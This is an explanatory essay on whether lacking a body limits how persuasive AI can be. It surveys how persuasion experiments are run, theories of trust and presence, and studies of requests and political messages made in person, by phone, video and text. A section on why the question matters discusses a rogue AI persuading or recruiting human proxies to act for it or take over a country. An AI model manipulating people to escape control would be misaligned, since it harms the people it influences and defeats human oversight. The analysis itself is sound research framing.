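# Does lacking a body limit how persuasive AI can be?

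## What the claim says and how persuasion is measured

AI persuasion means an artificial intelligence changing what people believe or do. The AI is usually a large language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text and can hold a written conversation on almost any subject. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, note that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, and that political campaigns reportedly use AI for two-way text conversations with voters. Human persuaders usually have more than text to work with. When a canvasser comes to the door, the person who answers also reacts to the canvasser's face, voice and posture. Some people conclude that lacking a body limits how persuasive an AI can be.

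Set out in steps, the argument is short:

1. Persuasion depends largely on embodied cues, the signals a body gives off, such as gaze, facial expression, gesture, touch and tone of voice.
2. An AI has no body.
3. So there is a limit to how persuasive an AI can be.

The claim depends heavily on the word "largely". If embodied cues are one of many things that aid persuasion, an AI without them is at a disadvantage but may make up for it in other ways. Lacking a body caps how persuasive an AI can be only if nothing else can replace those cues.

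The word "body" also covers two different things. Bodily presence is being physically in the same place as the person one is trying to persuade. Embodied cues, such as tone of voice and facial expression, don't require bodily presence, since people can hear tone over the telephone and see expressions on a video call. An AI that speaks aloud therefore already has some of these cues. So does an avatar, an animated or video face or figure through which an AI speaks on a screen, and a robot can share a room with someone. Strictly, step 2 holds only for an AI that types. Social presence, the feeling that one is dealing with another being, is separate and might arise without a body.

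### Who makes the argument

*Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) comes closest to stating the claim in print. Among the reasons AI might be less persuasive than people, it lists being "disembodied". Body language, speech patterns and physical mannerisms help us decide whom to trust, while an AI has to signal its authenticity through a digital interface. Burtell and Woodside add that a body gives people firsthand experience, so a restaurant review means more from someone who can taste the food. They also list AI's advantages. An AI can draft many replies and pick the most persuasive, it never tires, and it can check in with someone as often as suits its purpose. They end by warning that persuasive AI could contribute to a loss of human control, which suggests they don't consider the lack of a body decisive.

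Writers on particular professions hold step 1 more firmly. Monash Lens' *Six reasons AI technology will never take over from human teachers* (2018) says that people respond completely differently to a living body than to even the most realistic simulation, and that being looked in the eye by a person feels different from being looked at by a humanoid robot. INSEAD Knowledge's *Why AI Won't Replace Human Coaches* makes a similar case for executive coaching, where a nod or a held silence can do more than words. Teaching and coaching overlap with persuasion, but neither article is about changing a stranger's mind.

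The programmer Maciej Cegłowski reached the conclusion by a different argument. In the text of a talk, Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), he doubts that great intelligence gives one mind control over a very different one. He asks how Stephen Hawking would get a cat into a carrier. Hawking could model the cat's behaviour brilliantly and still fail to talk it in. An AI would also start out without a body, on a server, and "would have to talk to people to get what it wants." But Cegłowski's next example suggests that even an AI with a body might struggle, since Einstein, whom he describes as burly, does little better against the cat by force. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) repeated the cat example a decade later, in June.

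The blog post *Levels of superpersuasion* comes closer. It lists the lack of a physical form and of money as disadvantages for an AI, and compares a brilliant AI limited to one text or audio channel to a superhuman chess program allowed only half its pieces. It also says that a trusted adviser could achieve a lot without a physical form or money. None of these writers states both premises and the conclusion together, so the three-step version above is a reconstruction.

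Some doubts about AI persuasion are unrelated to bodies. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, accepts that chatbots persuade people in experiments but argues that the difficulty is getting people's attention in the first place.

### Why the limit would matter

Whether persuasion needs a body matters to people who worry about AI escaping human control. Until robots are as dexterous and as common as people, according to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), a rogue AI would need humans to act in the physical world. Persuasion is one way to get their help. The blog post *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* imagines an AI that picks a portfolio of human proxies and helps them take over a country. If persuasion needs a body, getting help this way would be much harder, and Cegłowski offers his cat as a reason to worry less. *The three main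 doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the opposite view, that a machine that thinks faster and better than a human could probably take over a human mind through a text-only terminal.

The claim that lacking a body limits AI's persuasiveness has several possible versions between "a terminal is enough" and "words alone do little."

### Four readings of the claim

- **(a) Text-only AI can barely persuade anyone.** To test this, researchers need a group who chat with a persuasive AI and a similar group who don't.
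- **(b) AI persuades less than a human who is physically present.** Here the human has to be in the room. An experiment in which both sides type takes away the human's body as well, and so cannot settle the question.
- **(c) The same AI would persuade more with a voice, a face or a body.** The clean test keeps the AI and its words the same and changes only the channel.
- **(d) A body matters only for some outcomes,** such as trust, costly commitments or doing what someone asks. This calls for several outcomes in one experiment, or at least for comparable experiments on different outcomes.

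Some of these claims can be true while others are false. If typed AI persuades well, (a) is false, but the other three could still be true. If an AI already persuades better than a person in the room, and a voice would make it more persuasive still, then (c) is true and (b) is false.

(b) could also be true for reasons that have little to do with bodies. *Levels of superpersuasion* asks why a mother can get her son to send flowers on Mother's Day when a chatbot can't. Part of the answer is that she is his mother and will be sad the next time he sees her. That influence depends on their past and future relationship, and it would work by letter. A commenter under *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* adds that the same words have a different effect when they come from a big, scary-looking man, someone who looks like a small child, or what people take to be an AI. So a comparison between a person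 in a room and a chatbot on a screen changes the body, the speaker's identity and usually the words too.

Hackenburg and colleagues avoided part of that problem by having human and AI persuaders type through the same interface, without telling participants which kind they were talking to. This makes the comparison fair for text but leaves (b) open. They acknowledge this, and suggest that human persuaders may do better, or worse, in settings such as courtrooms and negotiations, where rapport, standing and "embodied empathy" could count for more.

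If reading (a) is right, an AI confined to text is close to harmless as a persuader. Reading (b) is much less reassuring, because an AI that is somewhat less persuasive than a good canvasser may still change more minds by holding a million conversations at once.

### Reasons, manipulation and compliance

"Persuasion" has a wide and a narrow sense. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) uses the wide one, in which persuasion is influence on a person's beliefs or actions that the person could, at least in theory, resist. This includes both rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion works through relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to make a person's decisions worse. Deception,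 which plants a false belief, is a kind of manipulation. Coercion is not persuasion because it uses incentives that nobody could resist, such as an imminent threat of physical harm. Simon prefers the narrow sense, which covers only influence through reasons that people can inspect and reject, and so excludes manipulation.

Rational persuasion and manipulation are harder to separate in a conversation than in theory, as El-Sayed and colleagues acknowledge. Their example is a fitness coach who cites good evidence about the benefits of exercise while also shaming a client about their body. Experiments mostly measure persuasion in the broad sense, which includes both, because a rating scale can't distinguish them. The same ten-point change in someone's answer could come from a true fact, a false one or a flattering remark.

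The distinction is relevant to having a body. A steady gaze is no reason to support a carbon tax. If it helps, it's probably by making the listener trust, like or fear the speaker. That puts much of what step 1 describes closer to manipulation than to argument, and the big, scary-looking man is close to coercion. But a hesitant voice can be decent evidence that a speaker is unsure, and a sensible listener takes it into account. Still, lacking a body would probably limit an AI less when persuasion depends on the facts than when the listener has little to go on except the speaker.

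Compliance means doing what one is asked, and it can happen without any change of belief, as when someone signs a petition to get a canvasser off the doorstep. Belief can also change without compliance, since many people come to agree that they should give to charity and then don't. Burtell and Woodside define AI persuasion as altering beliefs, while El-Sayed and colleagues include behaviour. *Risks from AI persuasion*, a discussion paper on long-term dangers, also distinguishes beliefs that strongly inform what a person does from those that serve more to signal group membership, which are probably easier to change and matter less.

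Cegłowski's cat story is about compliance, since the goal is to get the cat into the carrier whatever it believes. The worry about rogue AI is also largely about compliance. If an AI needs someone to carry out an errand, that person's opinion of the errand is secondary to whether they do it. Yet most experiments measure opinions. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour were uncorrelated, so a result about one is poor evidence about the other.

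### How an experiment measures persuasion

The main attitude experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues illustrate the method well. Each participant first rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on three scales from 0 to 100, which the researchers averaged. A computer then randomly assigned the participant to a typed conversation with an AI persuader, a human persuader or a chatbot that did not try to persuade them. The persuasive conversations typically had six exchanges and lasted about 14 minutes. Afterwards, the participant rated the proposal again.

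Random assignment makes the groups alike on average before the conversations, so a later difference between them comes from the conversations or from chance. The active control group has the same kind of conversation with a chatbot, but on an unrelated topic. People's answers shift when a researcher asks the same question twice, and fifteen minutes of pleasant chat may make them more agreeable. The control group's answers shift for these reasons too, so subtracting its average removes their effect. Researchers also use the rating each person gave beforehand to adjust for their starting view, which makes the estimate much more precise.

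Dropouts can bias the results. If people who dislike the persuader quit halfway, those who remain will look more persuaded than the whole group was. Researchers therefore compare dropout rates between groups and check whether the result holds under unfavourable assumptions about the people who left.

An answer given a minute after the conversation is weak evidence of persuasion. *Risks from AI persuasion* gives two reasons: the measure is short-term, and people don't necessarily believe what they say they believe. A follow-up survey weeks or months later addresses the first problem and helps somewhat with the second, since a wish to please the researcher is unlikely to last that long. To measure compliance, researchers have to give people something to do. In one of their experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues let participants donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children and recorded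 how much they gave.

None of these precautions isolates the effect of having a body. Randomly assigning people to an AI or a human shows which persuader did better overall, but the two also differ in speed, knowledge and wording. To learn what a face or a voice adds, researchers have to assign the face or the voice at random.

### A worked example

Take an invented experiment with 400 people and the statement "The city should close its centre to private cars." An AI argues for the closure with 200 of them. The other 200 chat with it about houseplants. Average agreement on the 0 to 100 scale comes out like this:

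| Group | Before | After | Three months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI argues for closure | 45 | 54 | 49 |
| Chat about houseplants | 45 | 47 | 46 |

The first group moved by 9 points, but the houseplant group moved by 2 without anyone trying to persuade it. The percentage-point effect is the difference in average agreement between the groups, which is 54 − 47 = 7 points. Three months later, the difference is 49 − 46 = 3 points, so about 43% of the effect has lasted. Simon compares a shift of about ten points to going from mildly opposed to beer to lukewarm about it.

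Another team may have used a scale from 1 to 7, so the raw numbers can't be compared directly. To compare them, researchers divide each effect by the standard deviation, which measures how widely opinions spread around their average. If the standard deviation in the car experiment is 28 points, the effect is 7 ÷ 28 = 0.25 standard deviations. An effect of 0.4 on the 1 to 7 scale, with a standard deviation of 1.6, is also 0.25. But among people whose opinions are already closer together, with a standard deviation of 14, the same 7 points would count as 0.5, and the AI would look twice as persuasive even though it had moved people no further.

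Chance also affects the measured difference between groups. With 200 people in each group, and using only the ratings taken afterwards, the 95 per cent confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) is about 1.5 to 12.5 points. If people's ratings before and after have a correlation of 0.8, adjusting for the earlier rating narrows the interval to roughly 3.7 to 10.3 points.

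An average shift of 7 points can mean that everyone moved by 7 points, or that one person in ten moved by 70 and the rest didn't move. It doesn't mean that 7 per cent of people changed sides. The result of a referendum on the city centre would depend on how many people crossed the middle of the scale. If an AI were looking for a single helper, only the people who moved by 70 would matter, and the average doesn't show whether there are any.

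## Why a body might matter: theories of presence and trust

If lacking a body limits how persuasive an AI can be, a body must contribute something that words can't. Philosophers have suggested trust, shared risk and mutual understanding. Psychologists who study telephones and video links have suggested that some channels make the other person seem more real. Little of this work is directly about persuasion. Even if people trust or understand each other better in person, it doesn't follow that they change each other's minds more.

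### Trust and shared risk

The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus makes the fullest case that a body matters. In *On the Internet* (2009), he asks what people lose when they deal with each other at a distance. He uses "body" to include moods, being in a particular place, and exposure to disappointment, injury and death, as well as a face and limbs.

Dreyfus accepts that some kinds of trust don't require meeting in person, such as trusting a mail carrier to deliver the mail. But trusting someone to act in our interests even against their own is harder, and he thinks it requires each person to be vulnerable to the other. On his account, we learn to trust people by being in a room with them when they could hit or humiliate us, and seeing that they don't. We can't learn this through a screen, because nobody can hit us through it. Dreyfus suggests that this kind of trust goes back to the security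 of a caretaker's arms, which leaves us ready to trust people who touch us tenderly.

Dreyfus's main evidence is that investment bankers don't expect two chief executives to merge their companies through teleconferences alone. The two have to spend several days together, and they will probably settle the deal over dinner. This suggests that presence matters, but several days together also give them many more hours of talk. And Dreyfus is mostly concerned with deep, well-founded trust, whereas a persuader only needs the listener to feel trust, as fraudsters have shown by talking people they never met out of their savings.

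One of Dreyfus's own comparisons suggests the same conclusion. He fears that people will settle for contact at a distance as the infant monkeys in Harry Harlow's experiments settled for a dummy. With no real mother, the monkeys shunned a wire "mother" and clung to one covered in terry cloth. Dreyfus stresses the comfort they never had, but a cloth dummy was enough to make them cling.

### Sincerity as a costly signal

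Economists and biologists state part of Dreyfus's point more precisely. They call a signal costly when a dishonest sender loses more by sending it than an honest one does. Suppose a persuader gains *g* from a successful lie, and the listener has a probability *p* of finding out and making the persuader lose *L*. Lying benefits the persuader only if *g* is greater than *p* × *L*.

Say a neighbour recommends a roofer who secretly pays her £200 for each customer. If the roofer is bad, you have a 50 per cent chance of finding out about the payment, and she would then lose your friendship and her standing in the street, which she values at £2,000. Her expected loss from recommending a bad roofer is £1,000, which is more than the £200 she gains. An anonymous reviewer who took the same £200 would lose nothing.

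Having a body raises *L*, because someone who lies to your face risks being hit, causing a public scene or facing an awkward meeting next week. A chatbot risks none of these. A robot can be broken, but breaking it doesn't punish whoever chose its words. This is probably the best reason to expect a person in the room to be more persuasive than an AI when the listener is deciding whether to do something expensive or dangerous.

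Still, the formula doesn't require a body. *L* can be money, a professional licence or a reputation, such as the one a newspaper columnist risks in print. A company that runs a chatbot can lose customers and lawsuits. The listener's view of *g* matters too. Someone who believes that a chatbot has nothing to gain from lying doesn't need the threat of a penalty to trust it, and may trust it more than a salesperson who looks honest.

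### Understanding as coordination

In *Participatory Sense-Making* (2007), Hanne De Jaegher and Ezequiel Di Paolo focus on understanding rather than trust. They are enactivists, who hold that thinking is something a living body does in dealing with its surroundings. They object to theories in which a detached observer works out what someone else is thinking. They think much understanding arises between people as they coordinate their movements and speech. When two people meet in a narrow corridor and both keep stepping to the same side, their coordination prolongs the encounter, though neither wants it to go on.

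In the theory of participatory sense-making, social interaction is a coupling, or mutual influence, between at least two autonomous agents who regulate it as they interact. The coupling develops its own pattern, but both agents remain autonomous. Participatory sense-making happens when this coordination changes how each person understands a situation, sometimes producing meanings that neither could have reached alone. *Enactive Intersubjectivity* lists bodily parts of this process, including gestures, facial and vocal expression, and a "bodily resonance" between the two people.

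One of De Jaegher and Di Paolo's examples comes close to persuasion. On a video call with a slight delay, a speaker remarks that a presentation was pretty good. The delay causes a pause, which she seems to take for disagreement, so she adds, "If you're into that kind of work." The other person, who may have liked the presentation just as much, replies that someone has to do it. Neither was trying to change the other's opinion, but because of the delay they end up agreeing on a less favorable view of the presentation.

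De Jaegher and Di Paolo also describe an experiment by Lynne Murray and Colwyn Trevarthen in which babies and their mothers interacted over a live video link. When the researchers replaced the live picture with a recording of the mother from earlier in the same session, the baby became seriously upset. The mother's face was as expressive as before, but it no longer responded to the baby. De Jaegher and Di Paolo take this as evidence that ongoing engagement matters as well as expression. But the mother was never in the room, and the baby was upset by the loss of her responses. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the importance of responding live, which an AI can do, than for the importance of bodily presence.

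By De Jaegher and Di Paolo's definition, a conversation with a chatbot probably isn't social interaction. They define an autonomous system as one that keeps itself going under precarious conditions, as an organism does. If only one side is autonomous, the other is a tool or an object. But people can change their minds while using a tool. Coordination also doesn't guarantee agreement. De Jaegher and Di Paolo point out that a heated quarrel can be very well coordinated.

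The enactive approach also extends beyond gesture to language. *From participatory sense-making to language* (Cuffari, Di Paolo and De Jaegher, 2014) treats language as a form of social sense-making, which makes it harder to separate bodily understanding from words.

### Whether a machine can hold a conversation

Jobst Landgrebe, who founded an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith go much further. Landgrebe and Smith (2019), in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, argue that machines cannot master human dialogue at all, for mathematical reasons. Their argument has four main steps:

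1. Speech is a bodily activity. Speakers watch their partner's face and gestures, and continually adjust both their words and what they are trying to achieve.
2. What an utterance means depends on its setting and on the life histories of the people talking. In their example, Mary says something in the seventh round of a conversation that depends on the third. It reminds Jack of an experience she knows nothing about, and his answer makes sense to him but surprises her.
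3. The available mathematical models of processes in time can't handle this. Many of them assume the Markov property, which means that the next step depends only on the present state and not on the path that led there.
4. Conversation varies so much that nobody could ever collect enough examples to train a machine on it.

Landgrebe and Smith wrote in 2019 that no machine had come close to emulating dialogue. Language models have since made that claim out of date, at least for typed conversation, and the example of Mary and Jack helps explain how. A language model computes each new word from the conversation so far, so it can still use the third round when it replies in the seventh. It can't predict Jack's private memory, but Mary can't either, and she only has to reply sensibly once he brings it up.

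The second edition of *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2025) keeps its core argument and applies it to ChatGPT and other language models. Dreyfus, by contrast, dropped his first edition's pessimistic predictions about web search after Google appeared.

Landgrebe and Smith accept that machines can be useful in narrow contexts, and a short conversation about one policy is fairly narrow, so a persuader doesn't need to master all human dialogue. Their stronger point concerns what people learn from each other's bodies. Someone buying a used car looks for non-verbal signs of honesty, because the seller knows more about the car. The seller watches the buyer too. A canvasser who sees a frown can drop an argument that isn't working, while an AI confined to text has to wait for a typed objection. But an AI with a camera and a microphone could pick up many of the same signs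 without a face of its own.

### Presence and richness

The psychologists John Short, Ederyn Williams and Bruce Christie proposed social presence theory in 1976, drawing on British research on audio and video conferencing. TheorizeIt's *Social Presence Theory* quotes their definition of social presence, "the degree of salience of the other person in the interaction", which roughly means how strongly one notices the other as a person. Short, Williams and Christie treated it mainly as a property of the channel, with face-to-face meetings having the most and channels with fewer cues having less.

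Short, Williams and Christie thought that people should match the channel to the task rather than always seek more presence, as the blogger alexcornell (2019) explains in *Social Presence Theory*. Eye contact, for example, can express friendship or attraction, but also aggression. The theory also draws on work by Michael Argyle and Janet Dean, who proposed that people adjust distance, gaze and smiling until they reach a comfortable level of intimacy. If that is right, a persuader can have too much presence, and the listener will back away. Short and his colleagues also worried about the "coffee and biscuits problem", which is that people can't offer each other a cup of tea over a video link, however good it is.

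Media richness theory comes from research on managers. Daft and Lengel (1986), in *Organizational Information Requirements, Media Richness and Structural Design*, distinguish uncertainty from equivocality. Uncertainty is the lack of an answer to a clear question, such as why clerks are leaving, and a survey can reduce it. Equivocality means that people interpret a situation in conflicting ways and may not agree on what the question is. For example, no data can settle whether to buy another company, so managers have to talk it through. Daft and Lengel recommend richer channels for equivocal problems. Their definition of richness, the ability of information to "change understanding within a time interval", sounds much like persuasion.

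According to TheorizeIt's *Media richness theory*, richness depends on four things: feedback, the number of cues, the variety of language and personal focus. Face-to-face meetings rank highest, followed by the telephone, addressed documents and then unaddressed documents. Chatbots don't fit easily into that ranking. They lack only the additional cues, and by these criteria they are much richer than a letter because they reply within seconds, use ordinary language and can tailor each answer to the reader.

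The evidence for the theory is modest. Daft and Lengel cite their own earlier finding that people preferred to handle equivocal messages face to face, but that preference doesn't show that meeting works better. In *Rethinking Media Richness*, Dennis and Valacich (1999) judge that tests of the theory have not been very convincing, particularly for computer-based communication.

### The 7-38-55 figures

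Popular advice on public speaking often claims that words carry 7 per cent of a message, tone of voice 38 per cent and body language 55 per cent. The figures come from two small experiments that the psychologist Albert Mehrabian published with colleagues in 1967.

In one, Mehrabian and Morton Wiener played people recordings of single words, such as "dear", "maybe" and "brute", in positive, neutral and negative tones. The listeners judged how the speaker felt about the person addressed. In the other, Mehrabian and Susan Ferris played the word "maybe" in different tones alongside photographs of faces that showed liking, neutrality or dislike. Mehrabian and Ferris then combined the results into a formula:

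perceived liking = 0.07 × words + 0.38 × voice + 0.55 × face

Suppose someone says "dear" (+1) in a hostile voice (−1) with a hostile face (−1). The formula gives 0.07 − 0.38 − 0.55 = −0.86, so the listener sensibly concludes that the speaker dislikes them. But the weights describe how people judge liking when a word, a tone and a face conflict, and a single word can convey little. Neither experiment varied all three channels together, included an argument, or measured whether listeners' opinions changed.

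Mehrabian himself warned that the formula applies only when people communicate feelings or attitudes. It doesn't show that 93 per cent of all communication is nonverbal. But the experiments do suggest that if an avatar's face doesn't match its words, people may believe the face, and the AI might have been more persuasive using only text.

### Theories that expect more from words

*Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans* (Vonschallen, Schmiedel and Eyssel, 2026) summarises one of the best-known theories of persuasion, the elaboration likelihood model by the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo. In this model, people who are willing and able to think about a message take the central route and weigh its arguments. Those who aren't take the peripheral route and rely on surface cues, such as an attractive speaker or signs that others agree. Opinions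 formed this second way tend to be less stable.

Many embodied cues belong to the peripheral route, so the model predicts that a body helps most with listeners who are bored, distracted or struggling to follow, and that much of this extra persuasion fades. With attentive listeners, an AI that has good arguments should be almost as persuasive in text. Text also has surface cues, such as the number of arguments, so a long list of facts can sway a reader who doesn't check any of them.

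Rival theories give the body a larger potential role. In Shelly Chaiken's heuristic-systematic model, people can weigh arguments and use mental shortcuts at the same time, so a trustworthy face could make a good argument more persuasive. The unimodel, developed by Arie Kruglanski and colleagues, treats arguments and cues, such as the car seller's nervous voice, as the same kind of evidence from which people draw conclusions.

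Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's language model GPT-4 to test part of the elaboration likelihood model in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*. They ran two experiments, one on immigration and one on schools, each with about 1,800 Americans. Some participants read a single message. Others had a six-turn typed conversation, which the researchers expected to make them think harder and change their minds more. Each approach moved attitudes by roughly 2.5 to 4 percentage points compared with the control groups, but the conversations were not clearly more persuasive than one generic message. The experiments were large enough to detect differences of 2 points or more.

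One page of generic text persuaded people about as well as a live conversation. The conversations may not have made people think harder, or harder thinking may have produced as many objections as agreements. Either way, the result makes it harder to base a theory of persuasion on the enactive account of understanding, at least for short political arguments.

Joseph Walther's work challenges the idea that text is a cold medium. His social information processing theory holds that people who can't see each other extract social information from wording and timing, but need longer to do it. AURA Lab's *media richness theory* notes that this theory qualifies the assumption that text is permanently impoverished. In 1996 Walther went further with the hyperpersonal model, in which text can produce more intimacy than meeting in person. He gave four reasons:

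- Writers choose what to reveal about themselves.
- They can edit a message before they send it.
- Readers fill the gaps with a flattering picture of the writer.
- Each side responds to the other's idealised picture and starts to live up to it.

A chatbot fits much of Walther's description. It shows no body language, and readers can imagine whoever they like. If his model holds for AI, adding a voice or a face could reduce intimacy by correcting what readers had imagined. But Walther was writing about people who believed they were talking to another person, and readers may not idealise something they know is a machine.

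In *The Media Equation* (1996), Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass argued that people apply social rules to computers without meaning to. In one experiment, people who had used a computer as a tutor rated it more favourably when they answered questions about it on that same computer than on a different one. They were being polite to it, although it had no face and they would have denied doing so. B. J. Fogg built on this work, arguing that computers can use praise, reciprocity and similarity to persuade, as people do.

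A body could still strengthen the effect. Schmidmaier and Mayer (2026), in *Embodiment as Sociomaterial Factor in Empathic Agents*, argue that gestures, a human-like appearance and a constant presence at home could lead people to credit a machine with more empathy and social skill than it has. They also warn of emotional dependence. Their position paper reports no experiment, but it shows how someone can accept that text alone can trigger social responses and still expect a robot to trigger stronger ones.

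### What each theory predicts

The entries below describe what these theories imply about how persuasive an AI would be through each channel and what would happen as someone gets to know it. Many are inferences, because most of the theories predate today's chatbots and several are not about persuasion.

| Theory | Text | Voice | Avatar | Robot | Long acquaintance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreyfus on trust | Weak where deep trust matters | Little better | Little better | Still no shared vulnerability | Little help without shared risk |
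| Costly signals | Weak unless someone has a stake | No change | No change | No change | Helps if there is a reputation to lose |
| Enactive accounts | Limited by slow turns | Better if well timed | Better if it responds live | Best if it moves in step | Coordination improves |
| Landgrebe and Smith | Narrow topics only | Same | Same | Same | Fails as topics widen |
| Social presence | Lowest presence | More | More still | Most | No clear prediction |
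| Media richness | Good for clear questions | Better for muddled ones | Better still | Best for muddled ones | No clear prediction |
| Elaboration likelihood | Strong with attentive listeners | Adds surface cues | Adds more | Adds more | Lasts if arguments did the work |
| Hyperpersonal model | Strong | May weaken intimacy | May weaken it more | May weaken it most | Intimacy can grow through text |
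| Computers as social actors | Already social | Stronger | Stronger | Strongest | Reliance may deepen |

The theories differ most in their predictions about robots and long acquaintance. If a robot persuades much better than text with the same words, that supports social presence theory over the hyperpersonal model. If people come to trust a chatbot with high-stakes decisions after months of typing, Dreyfus was wrong about what leads people to give that trust, though he could still be right about when it is deserved.

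## Experiments on human persuaders in person, on video, by phone and in writing

Most theories of presence predict that people are more persuasive in person than in writing. Researchers can test this with human persuaders by having them make the same request or argument in person, on video, by phone or in writing. In these experiments, strangers are far more likely to do a favour when asked in person, but seeing or hearing a speaker has a much smaller effect on people's political views.

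### Asking strangers for a favour

*Ask in Person* (Roghanizad and Bohns, 2016) compared requests made face to face with requests made by email. In the first experiment, 45 students each asked ten strangers at their university to fill in a 44-item personality questionnaire without pay. The students were randomly assigned to approach people on campus or to email people from the university directory. The two scripts were as similar as possible, but the emails mentioned that the sender was a fellow student, since people approached on campus could see that for themselves.

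On average, 7.15 out of ten strangers said yes when asked in person and 0.21 when asked by email, a ratio of 34 to 1. The students who asked them had expected about five to say yes in either case.

That ratio exaggerates what a body adds. It is much easier to leave an email unopened than to overlook someone standing in front of you. The experiment also counted agreement differently in the two conditions. In person, the student marked each yes on a tally sheet. By email, only a completed online questionnaire counted, so someone who meant to do it later and forgot counted as a no. The emails may also have looked like junk. Near the end of the experiment, the university's ethics board asked the researchers to stop collecting data because it worried that students were spamming each other.

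The second experiment largely avoids the problem of unopened emails, because the request went only to people who had already agreed to fill in a one-page questionnaire for $1. They were asked to check a document for grammatical mistakes without pay. In person, an average of 5.43 out of 7 people agreed (78 per cent), compared with 2.43 out of 7 by email (35 per cent).

The email figure is uncertain because only 44 of the 210 people who received the email filled in the paid questionnaire, and Roghanizad and Bohns drew repeated random samples from those 44 to make up 30 groups of seven. But the 44 had presumably read the request, so unopened emails can't explain why about two-thirds of them refused it.

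Other differences remain, since a technician sent the emails in one batch from a made-up university address, whereas people on campus met an actual student. People who stop for a stranger may also be more obliging than people who answer an email. The researchers told the students to approach every sixth person they saw, to keep them from choosing people who looked friendly.

### Phone, video and live chat

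Comparing in-person requests with email alone can't show whether the face, the voice or the immediate reply matters, because email lacks all three. Roghanizad and Bohns later added phone and video. According to the abstract in beSpacific's *Should I Ask Over Zoom, Phone, Email, or In-Person?*, asking in person had an advantage over every other channel, and channels with sound or video had an advantage over email. *For best results, ask in person instead of over Zoom* (2021), a news article about the same research, recommends a phone or video call over an email or text when meeting in person isn't possible.

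A video call conveys both face and voice, so if persuasion still works better in person, sharing a room probably adds something more. Among the experiments on human persuaders, this comparison is the most direct evidence that bodily presence matters in addition to embodied cues. But it's also easier to end a video call than to get away from someone standing next to you, which could explain some of the difference.

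Getting an immediate answer may matter more than seeing a face. LSE's *People are more likely to promise to help you if you ask them in person or by phone* (2016) describes an experiment in which the economists Julian Conrads and Tommaso Reggiani used different channels to ask people to promise their help. By phone, 85 per cent promised, almost the same share as in person, and 78 per cent did in a live text chat. The share fell to 67 per cent for email at the office and 53 per cent for email at home.

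| Channel | Promised to help | Kept the promise | Helped, out of everyone asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | 85% | 51% | about 43% |
| Live text chat | 78% | 36% | about 28% |
| Email at home | 53% | 36% | about 19% |

The last column is the product of the first two. It is only a rough guide, because the differences in how many people kept their promises could be due to chance.

The text chat produced almost as many promises as the phone, even though participants couldn't see or hear each other. A chatbot also replies immediately. If this result carries over to machines, communicating by text makes an AI less persuasive by a smaller margin than the comparison between visits and emails suggests.

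### The same words with a voice or a face

Recordings let researchers keep the words the same, by showing one group a video and giving another group the transcript.

In *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text*, Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues (2021) tested 72 clips on 7,609 Americans. The clips were 48 political advertisements and 24 popular YouTube videos about COVID-19. For each message, the researchers randomly assigned participants to watch the video, read a transcript that also described the important visuals, or see nothing. Participants then rated how much they agreed with the message's main claim.

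Video changed attitudes more than the transcript did, by 0.08 standard deviations for the advertisements and 0.11 for the COVID-19 clips. If the standard deviation is 28 points on a 0 to 100 scale, as in the invented experiment on closing a city centre to cars, these differences are about 2 and 3 points.

Footage of a politician makes people surer that the politician said something, but only slightly more likely to agree with it. Wittenberg and colleagues also asked whether the events in each message had really happened, such as whether Senator Bernie Sanders had said that public colleges should be free. The advantage of video on this question was 0.26 and 0.28 standard deviations.

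Video's persuasive advantage over text is minimal in absolute terms, but the transcripts didn't persuade people much either. Compared with seeing nothing, reading them moved attitudes by 0.07 standard deviations for the advertisements and 0.14 for the COVID-19 clips. For the advertisements, video had roughly twice the effect of text.

If an AI already shifts opinions by ten points in text, a face that adds a fixed 2 or 3 points would help it a little, while a face that doubles the effect of its words would add another ten. The COVID-19 transcripts were twice as persuasive as the advertisement transcripts, but the gain from video was only slightly larger for COVID-19, which suggests that the gain is closer to a fixed amount. Two experiments on different topics are weak evidence for that, though.

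The bonus is also an imperfect measure of a body's effect, because the clips included edited advertisements and a handwashing demonstration, and people in a recording can't react to the viewer. The true figure could be lower, because a well-written article is probably more persuasive than a transcript. It could also be higher outside an experiment, where video may get more attention. Wittenberg found in *Is the Medium Still the Message?* (2023) that political videos tend to attract more interest on social media than text-based news articles, but that people in a controlled experiment had no consistent preference for video. In a further experiment, the effects of both video and text were still visible several days later.

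Much of the effect people attribute to seeing a speaker may come from hearing the speaker's voice. Schroeder, Kardas and Epley (2017), in *The Humanizing Voice*, filmed six people explaining strong opinions on abortion, the war in Afghanistan or music. They gave 297 other people the video, the audio or a transcript, and asked them to rate the speaker on traits such as being rational, refined and adult. The scale ran from −3 to 3, with 0 for an average person. Among those who didn't share the speaker's opinion, the average rating was 0.06 for the transcript, 0.63 for the audio and 0.82 for the video. The difference between text and audio is statistically clear, but the difference between audio and video could easily be due to chance.

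Schroeder and Epley found in *The Sound of Intellect* that professional recruiters thought job candidates were more competent and intelligent when they heard their pitches than when they read them. Seeing the candidates as well as hearing them did not make them seem more intelligent.

In a second experiment, Schroeder and colleagues measured something closer to persuasion than how thoughtful a speaker seemed. Eight voters explained whom they supported in the 2016 US presidential primaries, and 607 people watched, heard or read one of the explanations. Among people who disagreed with the speaker, persuasion averaged 2.49 on a scale from 0 to 6 when they could hear a voice and 2.10 when they could only read. The difference is 0.29 standard deviations, roughly three times the advantage Wittenberg and colleagues found for video. Video was again no more persuasive than audio.

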